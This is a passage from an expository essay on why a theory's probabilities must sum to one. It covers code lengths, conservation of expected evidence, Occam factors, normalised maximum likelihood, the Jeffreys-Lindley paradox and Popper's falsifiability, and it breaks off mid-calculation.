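The logarithmic score can be read as the length of a codeword. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, lists the score's direct interpretation in bits of information as one of its advantages. A good code gives shorter codewords to more probable messages. The ideal length for a message of probability P is −log₂ P bits, so a message with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a message with probability 1/8 takes three. A message with probability one takes no bits, because a receiver who is certain of the message doesn't need to be sent anything.

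Suppose a sender must report which of several observations was made, using strings of zeros and ones. To let the receiver know where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another. Leon Kraft proved in 1949 that the lengths L₁, L₂ and so on of such codewords must satisfy

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

We can read each endless string of binary digits as a number between 0 and 1. The strings that start with 0 fill the lower half of this interval, and those that start with 110 fill an eighth of it. In general, the strings that start with a given codeword of length L fill a fraction 2^(−L). If no codeword is the beginning of another, their portions don't overlap, so the fractions can't add up to more than one. Conversely, for any lengths whose fractions add up to at most one, we can build such a code by laying the portions side by side, starting with the largest.

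Ten observations can't all have three-bit codewords, because the sum in Kraft's inequality would be 10/8, which is more than one. Six can have three bits if the other four have four bits, since 6/8 + 4/16 = 1. The average length is then 3.4 bits, slightly more than the ideal of 3.32 for ten equally probable messages. The all-predicting theory gives each observation a probability of one, so all ten codewords would have length zero. The sum would then be 10, and a receiver who had been sent nothing couldn't tell which observation the sender had made. The sender would still have to specify the observation, just as Hutter found that one must still specify the place in the string that contains every possible universe.

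In coding, the limit comes from the need to tell messages apart, a reason that scoring couldn't supply. Statisticians who want to code data with whichever model in a family fits best face the same limit, so they must divide the best-fit likelihoods by their total, which gives the normalised maximum likelihood.

The correspondence is not exact. Codewords have whole numbers of bits, so the code length for a probability of 0.1 must be rounded, although coding many observations together makes the waste per observation as small as we like. Kraft's inequality also rules out only totals above one. With a total below one, the code leaves part of the interval unused, which makes it inefficient but still readable. Finally, the argument assumes that the task is to say which observation we made. Someone who wanted only to describe everything that exists wouldn't need to do that.

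### What one can expect to believe

If the likelihoods of a theory sum to one, nobody can expect in advance that an observation will raise its probability. To show this, take the posterior that would follow each possible observation, weight it by the probability of that observation, and add up. By Bayes' theorem, P(O) × P(T|O) equals P(T) × P(O|T), so the total is

P(T) × [P(O₁|T) + P(O₂|T) + … + P(Oₙ|T)]

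When the probabilities in the bracket sum to one, the expected posterior equals the prior. For the die from the drawer, a six has probability 0.245 and raises the theory's probability to 0.388, while any other result has probability 0.755 and lowers it to 0.0066. The weighted average, 0.245 × 0.388 + 0.755 × 0.0066, equals the prior of 0.1.

Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The psychiatrist violated it by treating both a child's report of abuse and the lack of one as evidence of guilt. In Yudkowsky's own example, the judges in the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631 also violated it, by treating both a wicked life and a good one as proof of guilt.

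The all-predicting theory breaches the same rule in numbers. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 to each of ten observations, while a rival gives each 0.1, and the two have priors of one half. Whichever observation we make, the posterior of the all-predicting theory is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Since all ten possible results raise the theory's probability to 0.91, any weighted average of the new probabilities is also 0.91, and the observer could have announced that number without looking. Such an observer would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the theory is true for 50 cents before the observation and buy it back for 91 cents afterwards, losing 41 cents whatever the result. If the all-predicting theory instead gives each observation a probability of 0.1, as the rival does, its own probability stays at one half.

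Conservation follows from the axioms, so it can't be used to persuade someone who rejects them. But anyone who wants observations to test a theory must give up likelihoods that make every result count in the theory's favour.

### Measures that need not sum to one

Several respected ways of handling uncertainty don't require the numbers to sum to one. In possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of their two possibilities, whereas probability theory would add their probabilities. At least one outcome must have a possibility of one, but every face of a fair die can have a possibility of one. This means only that there is no evidence against any of the faces. The theory measures evidence for an outcome separately, by its necessity, which is one minus the possibility that the outcome doesn't happen. Each face of the die has a necessity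 of zero.

In one of possibility theory's versions of Bayes' theorem, we multiply each hypothesis's possibility by the possibility it gave the observation, then rescale so that the largest result is one. Suppose the all-predicting theory gives all ten observations a possibility of one, while a rival gives one to the first and 0.11 to each of the others, in the same proportions as its probabilities of 0.5 and 0.056 in the earlier example. Both theories start with a possibility of one. If we make the first observation, neither changes, even if we make it a thousand times. If we make one of the others, the rival drops to 0.11. So the all-predicting theory no longer gains on the rival when we make the first observation, as it did when existence counted as likelihood. It still gains when we make any of the others, and its own possibility never falls below one.

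Glenn Shafer's plausibility functions, published in 1976, come closer to rewarding a theory that predicts every possible outcome. Shafer divides one unit of "mass" among sets of outcomes, which can contain one outcome or several. The belief in an outcome is the mass assigned to it alone, and its plausibility is the total mass of all the sets that include it. If there are ten possible outcomes and all the mass is on the set of all ten, each outcome has a belief of zero and a plausibility of one. The plausibilities then add up to ten, although the masses still add up to one.

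Suppose we compare the all-predicting theory, which puts all its mass on the full set of ten observations, with a rival that gives each observation a probability of 0.1. Each theory has a prior of one half. Dempster's rule, the standard method of combining such information, multiplies the masses, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. After any of the ten observations, the all-predicting theory has 0.5 and the rival 0.05 before rescaling, so belief in the all-predicting theory rises to 0.91. Allowing every observation therefore raises belief in the theory whatever we observe, which is the same breach of conservation as before.

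This result depends on Dempster's rule, and a rise that one can foresee before looking is a good reason not to use that rule for this comparison. We could instead read the undivided mass as ignorance about which probability distribution is right. The likelihood of the all-predicting theory is then anywhere from 0 to 1, and its posterior anywhere from 0 to 0.91, so we can't tell from the observation whether the theory has become more or less probable. This reading also fits the betting argument better. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) reports that the standard form of Shafer's theory fails the test of coherence if any two plausibilities must be comparable, but passes if some pairs may be left unordered.

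Aapo Hyvärinen's score, from 2005, drops the requirement that the total be one for a different reason. For a measurement on a continuous scale, a theory supplies a curve, the probability density, whose total area should be one. Dividing a curve by its normalising constant gives it an area of one, but this constant can be very hard to compute. In some Bayesian models it doesn't exist, because the priors for the adjustable parameters have an infinite total. Dawid and Musio explain that the Bayes factor then depends on an arbitrary multiplier. They propose comparing models by Hyvärinen's score instead, which uses only the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the density at the observed point. Multiplying a density by ten adds a constant to its logarithm but doesn't change the slope or curvature, so a theorist can't improve the score by scaling up the density.

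A theory that allows every value equally has a flat density, with no slope or curvature, and scores zero. Lower scores are better. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an observation at distance d from the centre scores

(d² − 2σ²) / σ⁴

When σ is 1, the bell curve scores −2 for an observation at the centre and +2 for one at a distance of 2. It does better than the flat theory when the observation falls within about 1.41 standard deviations of the centre. If the observations really follow the bell curve, the bell curve's average score is −1/σ², so the flat theory does worse on average.

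*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) extends the method to separate outcomes, with scores that may also use the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. Under scores that, like Hyvärinen's, ignore scale, a theory that assigns 1 to each of ten outcomes gets the same score as one that assigns 0.1 to each. Hyvärinen's score therefore avoids computing the total without rewarding a theory for increasing it by allowing everything. However, the comparison is no longer a Bayes factor, and Dawid and Musio note that scores other than the logarithmic one usually use the data less efficiently.

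In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, the probabilities of the possible next digits sum to less than one. The theory considers a computer running a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses, and defines the probability of a sequence as the probability that the computer's output begins with it. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another. After a given sequence, the next digit might be 0 with a probability of 0.4 and 1 with a probability of 0.5, leaving a probability of 0.1 that the program prints nothing more. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Adding "no further digit" as a third outcome brings the total back to one.

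If we know that another digit is coming, the missing 0.1 lowers the score unnecessarily. Dividing both probabilities by 0.9 would raise them to 0.44 and 0.56, which would improve the score whichever digit appeared. Solomonoff's predictor gives some probability to every sequence that a program can print, but it doesn't give them all the same probability. The output of a 100-bit program gets a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so on the logarithmic score the predictor can finish up to 100 bits behind a rival that predicted that program's output with certainty from the start.

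## How the sum to one penalises flexible theories

Many scientific theories leave a number to be estimated from the data. Someone who says that a coin is biased, without saying by how much, can work out the bias after tossing it and so fit any proportion of heads. This flexibility is a milder form of predicting everything. If each theory's probabilities must sum to one, a theory that could fit many different results has to divide that total among them, which leaves less for each.

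### An average over the possible biases

Statisticians call the adjustable numbers in a theory, or model, its parameters. For ten tosses of a coin, the fair-coin model has no parameters and gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails a probability of 1/1024. The unknown-bias model has one parameter, θ, which is the coin's fixed probability of landing heads. Before the first toss, all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally probable in this model.

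If we knew θ, the probability of a particular sequence with h heads would be θʰ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ʰ. Because we don't, the model's likelihood is the average of this quantity over all values of θ, weighted by their prior probabilities. For any data D and model M, it is

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) P(θ|M) dθ

For ten tosses, the unknown-bias model with a uniform prior gives each sequence with h heads a marginal likelihood, which many authors call the evidence, of 1/(11N), where N is the number of sequences with h heads. There are 252 sequences with five heads, so each has a marginal likelihood of 1/2772. The fair coin gives the same sequence 1/1024, so five heads favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. Only ten sequences have nine heads, and the unknown-bias model gives each of them 1/110, so nine heads favour an unknown bias by 9.3 to 1.

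Marginal likelihoods obey the normalisation principle. The sum of P(D|M) over every possible D can go inside the integral over θ. For each fixed θ, the probabilities of all the sequences sum to one, which leaves the integral of the prior, and that is also one. In the coin example, the number of heads can be anything from 0 to 10, so the sequences fall into eleven groups. Each group has a total probability of 1/11 (252/2772 for five heads), so the eleven totals sum to one.

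We can also calculate the marginal likelihood one toss at a time. After m tosses with k heads, the unknown-bias model gives another head a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2). For ten heads in a row, the successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. The estimate of the bias improves as the tosses come in, but each toss is scored using the estimate made before it. Anyone who chooses the bias after the tenth toss avoids this test because they have already seen the results.

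### The Occam factor

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, splits the marginal likelihood into the model's best fit to the data and a penalty for having had to find it. Suppose a model has one parameter, with a uniform prior over a range of width Δ. The prior density is 1/Δ throughout the range, so the marginal likelihood is the area under the likelihood curve divided by Δ. Let L be the height of the curve at its peak, where the parameter fits the data best. Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, define the curve's effective width δ as its area divided by its height. The area is then L × δ, and

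marginal likelihood = L × δ/Δ

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the parameter has the same shape as the likelihood curve, so δ is also the width of the posterior. The ratio δ/Δ, called the Occam factor, is roughly the fraction of the original range still plausible once the data are known, and it can't exceed one. The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest adequate explanation.

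With five heads, the best-fitting bias is 1/2, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/1024, the same as the fair coin does. The Occam factor is 0.37, so the sequence is 2.7 times as probable under the fair coin as under the unknown-bias model. With nine heads, the best-fitting bias is 0.9, which makes the sequence 39.7 times as probable as the fair coin does. The Occam factor of 0.235 reduces the unknown-bias model's advantage to a factor of 9.3.

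MacKay compares a model to a collection of submodels, of which the data rule out all but one. If the posterior width δ is a twentieth of the prior width Δ, the model was in effect twenty theories, and nineteen of them were wrong. With K parameters of the same kind, the Occam factor is (δ/Δ)ᴷ. Knuth and colleagues point out that extra parameters eventually stop improving the fit, because it is already perfect, while the Occam factor keeps shrinking. But a parameter that the data don't constrain doesn't shrink the Occam factor, since its posterior is as wide as its prior.

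Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply this reasoning to the orbit of Mercury. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun advances slightly on each circuit, and by the early 1920s astronomers had measured an advance of 41.6 arc-seconds a century that Newton's theory left unexplained. The measurement had a standard deviation of 2.0. Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Newton's defenders had proposed an unseen planet, a ring of matter around the Sun, a flattened Sun and a small change to the law of gravity, and each proposal contained a quantity they could adjust to match the measurement.

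Jefferys and Berger represent all these proposals by one "fudged" Newtonian theory. Its prior for the extra advance is a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation is 50, because a much larger effect would also have visibly disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. The best-fitting version of the fudged theory predicts exactly the measured value, 41.6, and so fits better than Einstein's theory by 1.24 to 1. But when its predictions are averaged over the prior, the fudged theory gives the measurement a probability density of only 0.0056, against 0.16 for Einstein's theory, so the measurement favours Einstein's theory by 28.6 to 1.

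### A perfect fit for every sequence

Averaging counts badly fitting biases against the unknown-bias model, and a supporter of the model might object that the coin has only one bias. If we instead scored the model by its best-fitting bias, which is the proportion of heads in the sequence, it could never score lower than the fair-coin model, because a bias of 1/2 is always available. The two would tie with five heads, and the unknown-bias model would score higher with any other number. We would therefore know before tossing the coin that the result couldn't favour the fair-coin model.

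The table shows the probability of a single sequence under each way of scoring. Sequences with fewer than five heads mirror those with more.

| Heads | Number of sequences | Fair coin | Best-fitting bias | Average over biases | Best fit divided by 4.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 1/4772 |
| 6 | 210 | 1/1024 | 1/837 | 1/2310 | 1/3902 |
| 7 | 120 | 1/1024 | 1/450 | 1/1320 | 1/2096 |
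| 8 | 45 | 1/1024 | 1/149 | 1/495 | 1/694 |
| 9 | 10 | 1/1024 | 1/25.8 | 1/110 | 1/120 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/11 | 1/4.66 |
| Total over all 1,024 sequences | | 1 | 4.66 | 1 | 1 |

The unknown-bias model's best-fit likelihoods sum to 4.66, whereas probabilities must sum to one. The excess is larger for a more flexible model. Suppose each toss has its own bias. For any sequence, we can set the bias to 1 for every toss that landed heads and to 0 for every toss that landed tails, and the model then gives that sequence a probability of one. The total over all 1,024 sequences is therefore 1,024. This model is a statistical version of a theory that predicts every possible observation. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, use a model of this kind to show why best fit alone leads to overfitting, in which a model matches accidents of the data that won't recur.

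Dividing each best-fit likelihood by the total over all possible sequences makes the probabilities sum to one. Shtarkov introduced this normalised maximum likelihood in 1987, and Rissanen argued in 1996 that it was the purest way to compare models by how briefly they let us describe the data. It gives each sequence a probability of 1/1024 under the model with ten biases. The marginal likelihood with a uniform prior on each bias is also 1/1024, because every toss then has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. With either method, the model that could fit any sequence makes the same predictions as the fair coin, so no sequence of ten tosses can favour one over the other.

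For the model with a single unknown bias, normalised maximum likelihood gives every sequence of ten tosses the same fraction of its best-fit probability, 1/4.66 or 21 per cent. Averaging over biases gives 37 per cent for five heads but only 9 per cent for ten. Five heads therefore favour the fair coin by 4.7 to 1 under the first method and 2.7 to 1 under the second, while nine heads favour an unknown bias by 8.5 to 1 and 9.3 to 1 respectively. Grünwald and Roos explain that no other set of probabilities summing to one guarantees as large a fraction of the best fit. The penalty for flexibility is the logarithm of the total, 4.66, and *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives it as 2.22 bits for ten tosses.

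Normalised maximum likelihood doesn't require a prior over the biases, but its results are close to those given by a prior that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed. The density of that prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1. With this prior, the marginal likelihood is 1/4161 for five heads and 1/5.7 for ten, closer to the last column of the table than the uniform average is. The two methods become almost indistinguishable as the number of tosses grows. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) shows that normalised maximum likelihood can be written exactly as a weighted average over parameter values, although some weights may have to be negative.

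Grünwald and Roos concede that a total of one doesn't by itself guarantee good results in practice, but they give further reasons to require it. It is the only total that lets us read the scores as code lengths, which must satisfy Kraft's inequality, or as the results of a series of predictions. It is also the only total that makes Bayesian methods a special case. Methods that use it typically settle on the right model as data accumulate, if that model is among the candidates.

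Experimental economists have a similar rule that doesn't use probabilities. Selten scores a theory by the proportion of observations it predicts correctly, minus the proportion of possible outcomes it allows. A theory that allows every outcome is always correct, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a theory that allows none. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, turns such theories into codes and also gets zero for a theory that allows everything, because it doesn't shorten the description of the data.

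### Predictions, not parameters

The model with ten biases has ten parameters and the fair coin has none, yet both give every sequence the same probability, so they get the same score. The penalty therefore depends on how much probability a model gives to results that didn't occur, not on how many parameters it has.

Jefferys and Berger give an example with no parameters. The compiler of a table of sines has to round the entries. About a hundred of them end in a 5 that could be rounded either way, and the compiler rounds these up or down at random. A rival then publishes a table with the same pattern of rounding. This match was certain if the rival copied the table, but had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the rival calculated the entries independently, because independent calculation is equally consistent with every possible pattern.

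Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, work through an example small enough to list every possible data set. Each data set marks the nine points of a three-by-three grid with crosses or circles, giving 512 possible data sets. In three of the models, a straight line divides the grid, with crosses more likely on one side and circles on the other. These models have one, two and three parameters, and only in the three-parameter model can the line move away from the centre. A fourth model has no parameters and gives every data set a probability of 1/512.

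The model with no parameters has the highest marginal likelihood for a large range of disorderly data sets, but a lower one than the other models for orderly data sets. Murray and Ghahramani suggest that it is in some sense a complex model, since it gives many different kinds of pattern the same probability. One orderly data set has crosses in two columns and circles in the third. Some settings of the three-parameter model fit it better than any setting of the two-parameter model, but the two-parameter model has the higher marginal likelihood.

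Murray and Ghahramani also observe that one could calculate the three-parameter model's probability for each data set and present the list as a model with no parameters. The list would make the same predictions and get the same score, so "parameter counting has no real meaning". The list would also take much longer to write out than the original formula, so the marginal likelihood doesn't penalise length of description either.

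An extreme example is the hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. Like Page's theory that nothing exists except your present experience, it has probabilities that sum to one and a likelihood of one, so only a low prior can keep its posterior probability low. MacKay justifies the low prior by pointing out that the hypothesis belongs to an immense class of similar ones. For ten coin tosses, there are 1,024 of them. If we give them equal shares of the prior, the class as a whole makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

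Counting parameters can lead to the wrong choice of theory in practice. Cueva compares two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In the version of expected utility theory that Cueva tests, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its value, so adjusting one has much the same effect as adjusting the other. In dual theory, one parameter sets the curvature and the other the height of the curve that turns probabilities into decision weights, and together they can match many more patterns of choice. The best-fit likelihoods sum to about 6.6 for expected utility and 167 for dual theory, and the penalties for flexibility are the natural logarithms of these sums, 1.88 and 5.12.

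Cueva simulated 10,000 experiments under each theory. When the data came from expected utility, two standard criteria, which penalise only the number of parameters, selected it 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A criterion based on normalised maximum likelihood selected it 99 per cent of the time, and did equally well on data from dual theory.

Large neural networks, a more familiar example, can have far more parameters than training examples and still predict new examples well, which is puzzling if every parameter counts against a model. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the networks combine a flexible range of possible solutions with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit, and that other kinds of model can do the same. A polynomial with a hundred terms can follow almost any curve. If its prior makes large coefficients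 on the higher powers improbable, most of its probability still goes to smooth curves, so its flexibility only slightly lowers the probability it gives to smooth data.

### The width of the prior

The Occam factor depends on the width of the prior, so a theorist can change a model's score by changing the range allowed for its parameter. *Bayesian model selection*, a teaching text adapted from a book by Sivia, gives the example of two people who hold the same physical theory but allow its parameter different ranges, both wide enough to include every value that fits the data. If one range is ten times as wide as the other, the model with the wider range has a tenth of the marginal likelihood. The text justifies this by saying that the person with the narrower range must have had some additional insight. MacKay treats the two as different models, because a model includes its prior.

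The tenfold handicap is permanent, even though the two people will predict the next result almost identically after enough data. This is because the marginal likelihood scores all of a model's predictions, including those made before there was enough data to estimate the parameter accurately. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) examines the separate question of how well the marginal likelihood predicts a trained machine learning model's success on new data.

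Dependence on the prior also produces the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, two standard deviations above the average for a fair coin. With the uniform prior, this result favours a fair coin over one of unknown bias by only 1.1 to 1. Getting 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses or 501,000 in a million is also two standard deviations above average, but these results favour the fair coin by 10.8 to 1 and 108 to 1. Yet a fair coin deviates this far only about one time in twenty, whatever the number of tosses, and many researchers would count each result as evidence against fairness. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives the general result. If the deviation stays at the same number of standard deviations, the Bayes factor in favour of the exact value grows without limit as the data increase,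 for almost any prior.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that the paradox hardly changes if the hypothesis specifies a small enough interval instead of one exact value, so it doesn't matter that real coins are never perfectly fair.

The Occam factor explains the pattern. In all three cases, the best-fitting bias beats the fair coin by about 7.4 to 1. But a million tosses leave only a narrow range of plausible biases, and the uniform prior gave a probability of 0.002 to the bias being within 0.001 of one half. If the bias could have been anything from 0 to 1, a value so close to one half would be a much bigger coincidence than a fair coin landing two standard deviations from the expected number of heads.

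Someone who expects small biases more than large ones has a different model, so they should use a different prior. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) examines a scale-invariant prior, which makes a departure between 0.001 and 0.01 as probable as one between 0.01 and 0.1. With this prior, a result a given number of standard deviations from the null produces the same Bayes factor for small and large samples. The paradox returns only when the sample is so large that the best-fitting departure is smaller than any the prior allows.

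A coin's bias must lie between 0 and 1, but some other quantities have no natural limits. For these, a theorist can increase the odds against a flexible model just by widening its prior. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) restates the paradox in this form. If Jefferys and Berger had given the fudged Newtonian theory a standard deviation of 500 instead of 50, Einstein's advantage would have been about 200 to 1 instead of 28.6 to 1.

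To meet this objection, Jefferys and Berger look for the prior most favourable to Newton. With a bell curve of any width, the odds for Einstein are at least 27.76 to 1. Narrowing the curve makes 41.6 an extreme value, and widening it leaves less probability near 41.6. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and decreases on either side, the odds are still at least 15 to 1. The choice of prior therefore affects how strongly the measurement supports Einstein, but within these limits it can't reverse the result. In the coin example, five heads in ten tosses can't favour an unknown bias under any prior, because no bias fits better than one half. But unlike the odds for Einstein, the odds for the fair coin can be as close to even as we like if the prior is concentrated closely enough around one half.

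Jeffreys pointed out in 1939 that an infinitely wide prior would impose an infinite penalty on any new parameter. Sivia replies that nobody is ever that ignorant. If there were a fifth force of nature, for example, its strength would have some upper limit, because everyone would have noticed a very strong one. Some critics think the problem goes deeper. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) takes Lindley's paradox as a sign that statisticians can stretch the Bayesian method beyond the conditions where it is useful.

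An improper prior, such as an equal weight on every number from minus infinity to infinity, has an infinite total. The marginal likelihoods then sum to infinity over the possible data, which breaks the normalisation principle. This problem led Dawid and Musio to Hyvärinen's score, but Grünwald and Roos describe a way to keep the Bayes factor. We use the first few observations to turn the improper prior into a posterior with a total of one, then compare the models only on the later observations.

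For the coin, a prior density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) has an infinite total because it rises so steeply as θ approaches 0 or 1. After one head and one tail, the posterior is uniform. If four of the next eight tosses land heads, the unknown-bias model gives that sequence of eight a probability of 1/630 and the fair coin gives it 1/256, which favours the fair coin by 2.5 to 1. But the first two tosses no longer help to test the models. For Mercury, a single measurement would turn a flat prior into a proper posterior, leaving no data to test the theories.

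### Kelly's objection

The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that this form of Occam's razor only reflects a bias in the Bayesian's priors. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he imagines a simple theory that can be true in only one way and a complex theory that can be true in k ways. To treat the theories equally, a Bayesian gives each a prior of one half and divides the complex theory's half equally among its k versions. The evidence then rules out all but one of those versions, which leaves the simple theory k times as probable as the complex one. But the surviving version fits the evidence just as well as the simple theory does, and is less probable only because its prior was 1/k of the simple theory's.

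The Bayesian could instead have given all k + 1 possibilities the same prior, and then the simple theory and the surviving version would have ended up equally probable. But giving the theories equal priors means giving the possibilities unequal ones, and vice versa. Kelly concludes that no Bayesian prior is fair and that one can only choose which bias to accept.

The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the priors, not the Bayes factor. The simple theory gave the evidence a probability of one. The complex theory gave it 1/k, because only one of its k equally weighted versions predicted it. The Bayes factor between the theories is therefore k under either choice of priors. If the simple theory and each version of the complex one start out equally probable, the complex theory as a whole begins k times as probable as the simple one, and the evidence makes the two theories equally probable. Kelly's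 alternative doesn't weaken the evidence, but it removes the guarantee that the simple theory will end up more probable.

The sum to one also does not favour the simple theory over the surviving version of the complex theory. Each made one definite, correct prediction, so the Bayes factor between them is one. The rule only stops a theorist from claiming the surviving version's perfect score for the complex theory as a whole. Kelly's main point still holds, because the rule does not show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

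If all of the infinitely many possible biases between 0 and 1 have equal priors, a bias of exactly one half has a prior of zero, and no number of tosses can raise it. Anyone who thinks that a coin might be exactly fair, or that Einstein's 42.9 might be exactly right, has to reserve some prior probability for that single value.

A similar problem arises inside a model, because treating parameter values equally depends on how we label them. If we spread the prior evenly over the square of the bias instead of the bias, the marginal likelihood of a sequence with nine heads and one tail rises from 1/110 to 1/66, while that of a sequence with nine tails and one head falls from 1/110 to 1/330. Jeffreys's prior gives both sequences about 1/108 under either labelling. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, interprets it as a uniform prior over the probability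 distributions in a model, rather than over the numbers that label them. This solves the problem within a model, but it doesn't tell us how to divide the prior between models.

Kelly's point about partitions applies to the data as well. The fair coin gives equal probabilities to the 1,024 sequences, and the unknown-bias model gives equal probabilities to the eleven possible numbers of heads, so which model spreads its probability more evenly depends on which list we use. Murray and Ghahramani note that a uniform distribution over either list might seem to be the one that makes no assumptions. The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the choice of list in this case. If we record only that there were five heads, the fair coin gives this a probability of 252/1024 and the unknown-bias model gives it 1/11, so the odds are still 2.7 to 1. They stay the same because, for a given number of heads, both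 models treat every order as equally probable.

Kelly rejects the Bayesian argument for the razor, but he and Mayo-Wilson defend the razor in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* by counting how often an investigator may have to retract a theory on the way to the truth. Suppose the data so far fit a straight line, but one investigator adopts a cubic law. If the data keep fitting a line, the investigator must eventually switch to a linear law, because otherwise they would never find the truth if the law is linear. Slight curvature may then force a change to a quadratic law, and later data may force a return to the cubic, making three retractions. An investigator who started with the line and moved to a more complex law only when necessary would have made two. This gives a reason to try simple theories first even if they are no more probable than complex ones.

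## What credit a theory that allows everything can still earn

A theory that allows every observation can still gain credit once its probabilities sum to one. If it gives each of n possible observations a probability of 1/n, it gains credit exactly when its rivals gave the actual observation less than 1/n on average, weighted by their priors.

The theory that a die is fair is of this kind, because it allows every face and gives each a probability of 1/6. A six counted against it, since the loaded die gave a six a probability of 0.95. But the loaded die gave a three a probability of only 0.01, so throwing a three favours the fair die by about 17 to 1. If the die came from the drawer in which one die in ten is loaded, a three raises the probability that it is fair from 0.9 to 0.993.

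No rival theory whose probabilities also sum to one can give every face a higher probability than the fair-die theory does. The loaded-die theory gives one face a higher probability and the other five lower ones. If the die is fair, five throws in six on average multiply the odds in favour of the fair-die theory by 17 and the other one divides them by 5.7, so in the long run those odds grow by a factor of about 7.8 per throw. If the die is loaded, the odds in favour of loading grow by a factor of about 4.5 per throw.

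When a theory has several rivals, the average of their predictions can hide what each one predicts. Suppose the rivals to a fair die are six loaded dice with equal priors, each landing on a different face 95% of the time and on each of its other faces 1% of the time. On average they give every face a probability of 1/6, just as the fair die does, so a single throw can't change the probability that the die is fair, but two throws can. A three followed by a five has a probability of 1/36 if the die is fair and about 0.0032 on average if it is loaded, which favours the fair die by 8.6 to 1. Two threes would favour loading by 5.4 to 1.

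### Theories that forbid nothing

Popper (1957), in *Science*, wrote that every good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He considered a theory unscientific if no conceivable event could refute it. Popper had come to this view in Vienna in 1919, after telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to that experience.

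Popper compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both by feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory explains the crime by repression and the rescue by sublimation.

If drowning a child and rescuing one were the only two things a man could do, a normalised version of Adler's theory might give each a probability of 1/2. Neither act would then favour Adler's theory over a rival that also gave each 1/2, and nor would a thousand such cases. Adler made the same mistake as a forecaster who predicts every face of a die and then claims a hit. But suppose another theory gives the rescue a probability of 0.99. A drowning would then favour Adler's theory by 50 to 1, even though Adler's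 theory gave a rescue the same probability as a drowning. A rescue would favour the other theory by about 2 to 1.

A theory can therefore lose support even if it rules nothing out. A fair die can land on six ten times in a row, with a probability of about one in 60 million, but that result would favour the loaded die by 36 million to 1. Popper noted in 1934 that no observation strictly falsifies a statement of probability, which is awkward for a criterion based on refutation. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence can make a theory's probability arbitrarily low without reducing it to zero.

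Because a theory's probabilities must sum to one, prohibiting some outcomes lets it give more probability to the others, and this is a reason to value prohibitions. If a theory says that a die can only land on five or six, it can give each of those faces a probability of 1/2. A five then favours it over the fair-die theory by 3 to 1, and a three refutes it. Popper also held that a confirmation should count only if, without the theory, we would have expected something incompatible with it. This is close to requiring that rival theories give the observation a low probability. His example was Eddington's eclipse observation, because nobody before Einstein would have expected starlight to bend by that amount.

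Hutter finds that falsifiability helps little in choosing between theories that have all survived testing so far. For any model, someone can write another that agrees with it about the past but suddenly departs from it in some future year. Both have the same likelihood so far, and both may be easy to refute later. If we prefer the model without the sudden change because it is simpler, that preference belongs in the prior in Bayes' theorem.

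### One observation or many

Page expects the best theory to lie between two extremes: one on which only our observation exists, which has a tiny prior, and one on which everything exists equally, which has a tiny likelihood. In 2007 he constructed an example where the trade-off between prior and likelihood can be calculated.

Suppose we list all possible data sets in order of complexity, and ours is number 1,000. The one-observation theory predicts data set 1,000 and no other, so its likelihood is one. Given the list, we can state the theory by giving the number 1,000, which takes about ten binary digits.

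The many-observation theory spreads its probability over the whole endless list and makes each data set slightly less probable than the one before. Page uses the geometric distribution

P(Dⱼ|T) = (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(j−1)

in which N is the average position in the list. The probabilities sum to one even though the list never ends. With N = 512, data set 1,000 has a probability of

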